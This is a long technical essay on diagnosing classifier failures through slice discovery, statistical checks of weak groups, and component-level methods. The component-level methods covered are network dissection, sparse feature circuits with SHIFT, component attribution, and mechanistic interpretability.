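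$\gamma$ sets how much labels and outputs count compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier labels an ill patient healthy, and the patient's X-ray could belong to either of two equally large groups. In both groups 90% of patients are ill, but the classifier labels 10% of group A healthy and 80% of group B. The X-ray's appearance is ten times as likely in A as in B. With $\gamma = 1$, A scores 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and B scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the image more likely belongs to A. With $\gamma = 2$, the label and output probabilities are squared, so A scores 10 × (0.9 × 0.1)² ≈ 0.08 and B scores (0.9 × 0.8)² ≈ 0.52, which makes B more likely. A high $\gamma$ groups similar mistakes, but it risks mixing images that have little else in common.

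To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to the result. Without the subtraction, it might describe a group of dogs in snow as "dog".

### Recovering known weak groups

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a trained classifier, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each classifier was at least ten percentage points less accurate on a group the researchers already knew about. The group was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or went against a correlation that the classifier had learned.

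Domino recovered the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but an engineer who relied on it would still have missed most of the weak groups. On photographs, it ranked the group's correct name first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault, which is impressive with thousands of phrases to choose from. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

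For photographs with a learned correlation, Domino did worse than sorting the images by true class and classifier output. The invented hospital shows how this can happen. Its classifier's false negatives are exactly the 50 unmarked ill patients, and its false positives are exactly the 25 marked healthy ones. Sorting the errors by type therefore isolates both groups, although a person still has to notice the mark.

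In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiology reports and image metadata as well as X-rays. They planted three faults in chest X-ray classifiers and measured what share of the ten images most typical of a discovered group belonged to the weak group. The table compares some of their results with the weak group's share of all the classifier's mistakes.

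| Planted fault | All mistakes | Images only | Metadata only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correlated with medical devices | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Few side views of ill patients | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Wrong labels on frontal views | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Metadata worked so well for side views because it records the view. For wrong labels, the method did little better than leaving the mistakes unsorted. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups in each run, and a user who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which group was best.

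### Weak groups that arise by chance

Anyone who examines enough groups will find some with a high error rate. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time whatever the input, and somebody divides 2,000 test images into 100 groups of 20. On average, the groups will look like this:

| Mistakes in the group | Error rate | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 |
| 1 | 5% | 27 |
| 2 | 10% | 29 |
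| 3 | 15% | 19 |
| 4 | 20% | 9 |
| 5 or more | 25% or more | 4 |

Four groups appear to have at least two and a half times the usual error rate, although the classifier has no weak groups. Someone looking at the images in these groups could probably think of a reason for the apparently high error rates.

Testing the groups on new images is fairer. On another 20 images per group, the four groups would average two mistakes each, and usually none would reach five. But this check can miss real problems. A group with a true error rate of 25% has only about a one-in-three chance of having five or more mistakes in both samples.

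In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a method like Domino to find groups of dog photographs, then had GPT-5 mini describe them. The classifier identified the breed correctly in 90% of test images but in only 71% of one group, whose description mentioned cluttered backgrounds and low resolution. The lower accuracy could be due to chance, even though the description sounds like a good explanation, because the group had only 14 images and the classifier got four wrong. A classifier with a 10% error rate would make at least four mistakes on 14 images about 4% of the time. If all nine groups had been that small, the chance of at least one such result would have been about one in three.

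*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) estimates how large a difference in error rate can arise by luck. Its method is for language models but would work equally well for classifiers. The researchers list yes/no properties of the inputs and compare error rates with and without each one. They then randomly shuffle the yes/no values to create "decoys". If 5% of decoys show a difference of 20 points or more, about two of 41 real properties should show one that large by luck.

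They simulated an audit with 41 properties, 115 examples and no real weak groups. Their method picked out at least one property 23% of the time. Requiring the pattern to hold in a separate part of the data reduced this to 8.5%, and adding a standard statistical correction reduced it to 1.4%. But when they simulated a real difference of 15 percentage points, their method confirmed it less than 4% of the time. An audit this small that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no weak groups.

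Larger datasets can reveal differences in accuracy too large to be due to chance. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports groups of chest X-rays on which a classifier was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% for most groups. Comparing patients by recorded attributes had not revealed any group with accuracy that low. In a collection of skin lesion images, accuracy was 5% on a group of 738 images.

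How a method assigns new images to groups also matters. If it uses their labels and the classifier's outputs, it can put new mistakes in the same group, and the error rate will again be high because of how the images were assigned. A convincing check assigns images by their content alone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) fits a simplified Domino to one set of images and runs statistical tests on another.

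### What people make of the groups

A developer usually can't act on a group until someone has worked out what its images share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then used two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in which it tended to miss the object. PlaneSpot, which comes from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), groups images using a two-dimensional representation. As a naive baseline, the researchers also made groups by picking at random from the network's mistakes.

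Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each saw 20 images from each of 12 groups and described in words where the network did badly. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each.

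| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

The only statistically significant difference in correctness was between Domino and the random mistakes. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were wrong, and people who saw only random mistakes were correct about a third of the time.

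How well a description fitted the images barely predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from those tools. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools select a disproportionate share of misclassified images. Suppose a network misses 10% of all giraffes, including 20 of the 200 that stand behind fences. A tool might return only those 20. Users would conclude that the network has trouble with giraffes behind fences, although it recognises the other 180 and also misses 10% of giraffes elsewhere.

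Three people described each group, and for 75% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one description differed from the others. The study didn't include heat maps, so we can't use it to judge whether these tools are more useful than heat maps for finding groups on which a classifier fails.

### Asking a language model what to look for

Some newer methods begin with descriptions and then look for matching images. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) ask GPT to suggest properties that might cause mistakes, such as pose or background clutter, and to tag every image with them. A program then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier has low accuracy, ignoring combinations with fewer than ten images.

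For a network that distinguished five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 combinations of three tags on which accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below average. One combination suggested that the network had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears. Many of these combinations must overlap, and some probably had low accuracy by chance, since a combination can cover few images. A repair experiment gives better evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues added 500 training images chosen from the weakest groups, accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data.

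*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier's activations to choose which properties to test. It maps the activations into a space shared by images and text, and subtracts the average for misclassified images of a class from the average for correctly classified ones. It then retrieves the sentences closest to this difference. For pneumothorax, the sentences came from radiology reports and often mentioned chest tubes. GPT-4o used them to propose properties that the classifier might rely on, and a program compared accuracy on images with and without each property. The classifier correctly identified roughly 98% of pneumothorax patients with chest tubes and 31% of those without.

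The true gap is probably smaller. LADDER labels images as showing a tube or not based on the classifier's activations, so its "no tube" group may contain a disproportionate number of patients the classifier would have missed anyway. In Ghosh and colleagues' repair experiment, accuracy for patients without tubes was 60.3% before correction. Retraining the last layer on data balanced with LADDER's labels raised it to 76.2%, more than any of the five other correction methods in their main comparison.

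The task is easier when a person already has a group in mind. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a language model to find the inputs that match a user's description. In a test with 26 groups, it identified all seven on which a model did significantly worse, with one false alarm. A person can also help by checking some inputs by hand. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) recovered several known groups of toxic-comment errors using 2–10% of the available labels for group membership.

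Automatic descriptions can miss obvious features of a group. When Alblas and colleagues applied their method to images of military vehicles, the groups largely matched the three videos that the images came from. Accuracy was only 44% on a group taken almost entirely from one low-quality video, but GPT-5 mini's description didn't mention the poor quality. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) shows a group of women whom a classifier mistook for men. Domino's explanation for this group was "man".

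Konforti and colleagues argue that such descriptions are unreliable because they come from an outside model with no access to how the classifier reaches its outputs. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then choose a class from those predictions alone. It groups mistakes by their concept predictions and changes the predictions one at a time to see which matter most.

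One network added two handwritten digits. In one group of mistakes it output 5 instead of 6, and the concept predictions showed that it had classified a 3 on the right as a 2. In another group it classified both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong. Most pairs of 1s in the training data were red, so it contained few examples like these uncoloured ones. A developer would need clearer examples of the digit 3 to fix the first group and more uncoloured pairs of 1s to fix the second. On this task, 95–100% of the images most typical of the matching groups belonged to the known weak groups, compared with 41–44% for Domino. But the method needs a classifier that predicts concepts, usually with concept labels for its training images, so it can't directly explain an ordinary network.

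### Error rates without reasons

The main advantage of slice discovery is that anyone can test its findings on new data. If a developer thinks a classifier misses half of all sick patients without chest drains, others can collect more such patients and count the misses. They can't check a heat map this way, because it doesn't come with an error rate. Slice discovery also scales better, because people can review a few dozen groups more easily than thousands of heat maps, although clustering the heat maps reduces that work.

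An error rate doesn't show why a classifier fails. Domino uses nothing from the classifier except its outputs, so it would find the same groups for two classifiers with the same outputs, even if one relied on signs of disease and the other on the patient's position.

These methods also can't measure errors on inputs that are missing from the data. To address this, Chen and colleagues had GPT propose combinations of tags that might cause errors, even if no test image has them. The bear classifier's accuracy on these combinations was 18.4% below its overall accuracy, so GPT's guesses were useful, but the researchers still needed suitable images to confirm them. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks mostly contain simple spurious correlations, so it is also unclear how well any of these methods find subtle faults.

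Slice discovery fits the broad definition of post-hoc explanation. An accurate description of a weak group helps people predict new mistakes, which heat maps failed to do for the two kinds of fox. But the description seems closer to a statement of what needs explaining, because it usually locates the errors without identifying their cause. Similarly, a climate scientist may know that a simulated Arctic is too warm without yet knowing which part of the model causes the error. Konforti and colleagues' adding network is an exception, because its concept predictions show whether it misread a digit or added wrongly.

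## Tracing a neural network's errors to its components

Konforti and colleagues could tell whether their network had misidentified a digit or added incorrectly, because they had trained it to identify the digits before adding them. Most classifiers don't have labelled stages like these, so to trace an error to a component, researchers first have to find components inside the trained network and work out what each one does.

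### Instrumental, statistical and component-level understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues want machine-learned climate models to be as easy to diagnose as physics-based ones, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs, for instance its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding means being able to say how the model's outputs depend on its inputs and whether that dependence makes sense. Component-level understanding means being able to identify the part of the model, such as a layer, that caused an error or was the main reason for a success. In the invented hospital example, the 92.5% accuracy provides instrumental understanding, and a faithful heat map that highlights the scanner's mark provides statistical understanding. Component-level understanding would require knowing which unit responds to the mark.

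O'Loughlin and colleagues claim that post-hoc explanations can provide only statistical understanding. Their main example is a study of neural networks that add fine detail to coarse climate data. For one network, gradient maps indicated that air temperature at several heights mattered most for predicting temperatures near the ground. A scientist might trust the network more after learning this, but would still not know how it produces its predictions or what to change if they were wrong.

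In a footnote, they say that a reliable statistical relationship could be worth more than knowing how a single component works, since many behaviours arise from interactions between components.

### Components that people designed

Two of their three examples of component-level understanding in machine learning involve parts that people designed. One concerns clouds. A neural network can learn to estimate how clouds affect a climate model's grid cells, but nothing stops an ordinary network from creating energy or water out of nothing. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, compared two ways to prevent this. Their network receives 304 numbers describing the atmosphere and predicts 218 numbers describing the effects of clouds. Four conservation laws connect the inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. As *Enforcing Analytic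 Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019) explains, they cover energy, water and two kinds of radiation. All four are linear, so a single table of numbers $C$ can express them:

$$C\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix} = 0$$

One method penalises the network during training for breaking these laws. If $\mathcal{P}$ measures the violation, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{P} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}$$

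where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The other method changes the architecture. The network predicts only 214 outputs, and added layers calculate the other four from the laws. If three outputs must add up to 10 and the network predicts 6 and 3 for two of them, the third has to be 1.

Beucler and colleagues trained the networks on a simulated planet covered by ocean, then tested them on a similar climate and on one with a surface 4 degrees warmer.

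| Network | Error, similar climate | Violation, similar climate | Error, warmer climate | Violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Small penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.01) | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Large penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Conservation layers | 169 | Almost 0 | 567 | Almost 0 |

The added layers clearly explain why the last network obeys the laws. They explain less completely why it performs better under warming than the unconstrained network, because both networks with a penalty did even better without added layers. O'Loughlin and colleagues prefer the layers because their role is obvious, and they liken the penalty to correcting a climate model's output afterwards. This comparison seems unfair, because the penalty acts during training and can affect everything the network learns.

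Modellers still use such constraints. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes networks that imitate a whole climate model, trained with and without a constraint on global energy. The constraint was added partly because an earlier network had clearly failed to conserve energy in a simulation where carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled. It applies the same temperature correction everywhere at the end of each time step. This balances the energy budget whatever went wrong earlier in the step, so it doesn't help find the part of the network that caused the imbalance.

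The other designed component is a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. A weather-forecasting network that used one became unstable in forecasts beyond about ten days and had problems near the poles. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, the developers traced the instability to the transform, which treats a map of the world as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join, so the top of the map is next to the bottom. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and their network stayed stable for a simulated year (1,460 steps). *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026) reports that several weather and climate models now use such spherical layers.

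Like the CESM2 diagnosis, this one is convincing because the suspected part contained a mistake that people could recognise without looking at the forecasts. In this case, it treated the Earth as flat. The evidence is weaker, however, because changing the transform also meant training new weights.

Neither of these networks is a classifier, and both successes depended on designing or redesigning the network. It's hard to see how to do the same for a network that tells wolves from huskies. No known equation links the pixels of a photograph to the correct label, so nobody can add a layer that enforces one. A developer may also receive a network that somebody else has already trained.

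### Units found by switching them off

In the third example, *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) identified components after training, in networks that generate pictures of churches and rooms. They looked for units that were active in the same places as particular objects, such as trees. Since a match might be only a correlation, they switched sets of units off or forced them on. Switching off the tree units removed trees from the pictures but left the buildings. The researchers also found units that produced visual glitches, and improved the pictures by switching those off.

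This approach is easy to apply to a picture generator because people can see the glitches, but it also works on classifiers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The method, network dissection, compares the areas where a unit is most active with the areas that another program has labelled with each of 1,825 concepts, then names the unit after the concept that overlaps best. One unit detected aeroplanes, although no training label mentioned them.

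The researchers then measured how much each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer mattered for each class. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's task was to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Units left on | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
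| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

With only 20 of that layer's units, the network keeps most of its ability to recognise ski resorts, and without those 20 it does little better than guessing. This comes close to showing which units produce the network's success on that class. The other classes gave similar results.

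But classes share units. If each of the 365 classes has 20 important units, the average unit among the 512 is important to about 14 classes. Switching off the snow unit to fix a mistake about ski resorts might therefore cause new mistakes about mountains. The ranking is also better at finding the causes of successes than of failures, because the units at the top are those whose removal lowers accuracy most. A unit that causes errors would be near the bottom. Bau and colleagues found that removing the least important units could improve accuracy on a class.

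### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name and risky to remove. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the activations, like a concept vector in TCAV, but people name it after the autoencoder has produced it instead of choosing the concept beforehand.

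Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. An autoencoder writes the activations $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the part that the features miss. Training minimises the size of $\epsilon$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

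A layer with only two units shows what the penalty does. Let medical words have the direction (1, 0), university words (0, 1) and words about women (0.6, 0.8). A biography with a strength of 2 for medical words and 5 for words about women has the activations

$$2\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$$

Strengths of 5 for medical words and 4 for university words would give the same activations, but those strengths add up to 9 instead of 7, so the penalty favours the correct account. Removing the feature for women leaves (2, 0), which is only the medical part. Switching off the first unit instead would leave (0, 4), which loses the medical part and keeps some of the gender signal.

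### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier built on Pythia-70M. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not show whether the task was to identify profession or gender.

Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

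1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with a large effect. These features and the connections between them form a *sparse feature circuit*.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The first step applies integrated gradients inside the network to estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is not a problem here, because each estimate concerns changing only one feature, and only to zero.

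The circuit had 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one most strongly, checked which words it made the language model more likely to produce, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows the percentage of people whose profession its outputs matched, and the percentage whose gender they matched. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

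| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the researchers repaired it without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. They also tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

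The result depended heavily on human judgement about which internal features were irrelevant. People made a similar judgement when they marked irrelevant words for Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier, but one internal feature can cover many words that suggest a woman. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted signal beforehand, but Marks and colleagues did know it, since they had built the training set around gender. The test would be stronger if the people judging the features had never heard of the problem. The features were also easy to judge, because most people know that gender isn't part of the definition of a nurse. Deciding whether a texture in an X-ray is relevant to pneumonia would be much harder.

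The repair also worked only because the classifier had learned something about professions as well as gender, unlike the classifier in the invented hospital example, which responded only to the scanner's mark.

In this study, the autoencoders missed 1–15% of the variation in the network's activations, and removing the missed part from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model in a grammar test. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a paper on autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, also presents circuits for a profession classifier based on Pythia-70M. These circuits include error terms that affect the output but that no feature captures. A person who inspected only the features would miss a shortcut in these error terms.

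### Scoring every component at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, skip the step of naming components. Their method, component attribution, is very similar to LIME, but it switches off parts of the network instead of hiding parts of the image:

1. Choose the components, such as the network's filters.
2. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of them, run the network on an image and record the result. Repeat this many thousands of times.
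3. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which components are on.

The result is the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. It is negative when the network is wrong. If $S$ is the set of components left on, the linear model is

$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

A negative $w_i$ means that component $i$ pushes the network away from the right answer on this image.

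Shah and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict what would happen when they switched off new random sets of components. For ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results. Predictions based on switching off one filter at a time had a correlation of only 0.34.

They then used the scores to edit networks without retraining. The editing method compares each component's average score on the images to be fixed, $T$, with its average on a reference set, $R$:

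$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average score, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores, and $|T|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of images in $T$ and $R$. The method switches off the components with the most negative $\tau_i$ because they do more harm on the failing images than elsewhere.

| Images to be fixed | Components switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
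|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 (0.9%) | 64% | 83% |
| Worst group in CelebA | 26 (0.1%) | 47% | 85% |
| Small photographs with a planted blue square | 25 (1%) | 37% | 84% |
| Household objects with misleading words added | 300 (0.4%) | 51% | 89% |

Waterbirds is a standard test in which most birds appear on a matching background of land or water, and CelebA is a set of face images. Accuracy averaged over groups didn't fall on Waterbirds, but the CelebA edit lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by about 5%. The edit for misleading words also raised accuracy on photographs of real written labels from 54% to 86%.

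These edits needed only 20 images from each group for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 10 or 15 pairs of images for the other two problems. But someone had to know which images to collect. Component attribution therefore starts with a known group of failures, which is what slice discovery produces, and looks for the parts of the network responsible.

Shah and colleagues also corrected individual mistakes. Switching off three filters changed the network's label for one photograph from "keyboard" to the correct label, "ballpoint pen". They could fix every mistake on ImageNet's validation images this way, one edit at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy.

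It is doubtful whether these edits locate the cause of each mistake. If an image is near the borderline between two classes, many different edits might change its label. The part whose change repairs a result may not be the part at fault, as with Gleckler's corrected heat calculation. The edits that fixed whole groups of mistakes are better evidence, since the same few components had to account for many failures. The keyboard edit also had the largest effects on other images with similar features, such as pen-like objects, so its effect was not limited to one borderline image.

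Researchers disagree about whether locating a behaviour helps them edit it. Peter Hase and others found in 2023 that knowing where a language model stores a fact doesn't necessarily help people change it. Shah and colleagues cite this finding, but think their own results support the view that locating a behaviour helps.

More recent edits to image classifiers have had mixed results. Kauffmann and colleagues removed text-sensitive parts of CLIP, which worked well. But in one of Delzer and Bender's tests, using validation images to choose which layer to edit led to the wrong one, which would have misled anyone trying to find where the network handled the shortcut. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CelebA are also rare, so validation images could be similarly unreliable for choosing how many components to switch off.

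### Fuzzy modularity in networks

Errors are also harder to trace when components can replace one another. Suppose two filters both detect a scanner's mark, and the margin is 4 if at least one of them is on and −2 if both are off. When both are on, switching off either one alone leaves the margin at 4, so a method that tests one component at a time gives both filters a score of zero.

Component attribution does slightly better. If it switches off 5% of components at random, then in the runs where one of these filters is off, the other is also off about 5% of the time. Each filter therefore gets a score of about

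$$0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$$

The linear model predicts that losing both filters would lower the margin by 0.6, but the actual drop is 6. Switching off more components in each run would make such pairs easier to detect, but would also damage the rest of the network more. Even at 5%, zeroing filters puts later layers into states that never occur in normal use. LIME has a similar problem with blanked-out patches. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that their method also works when they weaken components instead of switching them off.

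The filters in ResNet-50 seem to interact in a way that resembles the fuzzy modularity of climate models, in which the effect of one part depends on the others. When researchers switch off 5% of the filters, the sum of the filters' separate scores has a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effect. Squaring that correlation suggests that the sums account for about 40% of the variation in the effect. Interactions probably explain much of the rest, though errors in estimating the scores also contribute.

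Climate modellers usually work with the modules that they or their predecessors wrote, but people who study a trained network can choose how to divide it up, and their choice can greatly change how many components they need to explain its behaviour. When Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The error terms somewhat bias this comparison against neurons, because each one can contain a lot of information. Still, Creel's point that engineers can't decide which of many overlapping units to modify may apply more to neurons than to better-chosen components.

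### The case for mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by finding its working parts and how they interact. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They think that people need to understand how the whole system works to anticipate what it will do in new situations, and that applying a separate explanation method to each practical question doesn't provide that understanding.

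Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on an image classifier called InceptionV1. Olah's team noticed units that seemed to detect curves, and traced the connections feeding into them back through five layers. They tested the units on natural photographs, then on artificial images to rule out that the units were detecting particular curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe.

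Rebuilding the circuit is a much more demanding test than most heat maps face. But the circuit explains something the network does well, and Kästner and Crook don't report that it helped anyone trace a wrong label. Their CLIP example is closer to a diagnosis. CLIP labelled an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a piece of paper with the word "phone" to it. A heat map could highlight the paper, but wouldn't explain why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers found units deep in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other words. Shah and colleagues' edit then largely removed this weakness by switching off a small share of the components.

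Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can study large networks without inspecting every parameter individually, which would be impossible, because the same patterns often recur and some of the work can be automated. In their view, artificial networks are also easier to study than the brain, which neuroscientists still don't understand after decades of effort, because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment they like. Networks may not divide neatly into parts with separate functions, but Kästner and Crook regard this as a matter of degree that only further research can settle.

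These are reasonable grounds for trying, but the amount of work involved is a more serious worry. The curve circuit is a small part of an old network, and analyzing it took a team of specialists a lot of work. Kästner and Crook accept that such research may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They also suggest that regulators could require some mechanistic understanding before approving a system, and that the resulting delay would give politicians time to react.

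### Does this still count as post-hoc explanation?

Network dissection, SHIFT and component attribution are post-hoc explanations in the broad sense, because each uses a separate procedure to explain a network after training. Under that definition, O'Loughlin and colleagues are wrong that post-hoc explanations can provide only statistical understanding, and one of their own examples is a counterexample. In that example, Bau and colleagues dissected a generator that had already finished training, and nobody had designed its tree units.

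They could reply that by "post hoc" they mean methods that relate inputs to outputs, such as LIME and SHAP. That would make their claim true by definition, but it would draw attention to the wrong difference. LIME and component attribution apply almost the same procedure to a finished model. LIME is limited to inputs because it switches off parts of the input, not because it comes after training. Looking inside the network isn't enough to trace errors to components. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the activations of an internal layer but produces a map of the input.

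Kästner and Crook think mechanistic interpretability differs from other research on explanation in how people combine methods to develop and test hypotheses, not in which methods they use. By this standard, a single table of component scores could contribute to a mechanistic explanation but would not be one by itself. The same could be said of the heat maps that led Lapuschkin and colleagues to edit photographs of horses.

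For someone checking a classifier, access to the network may matter more than any of these distinctions. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital could apply it to a program running on a company's server. To switch off filters or train a sparse autoencoder, the hospital would need the network itself.
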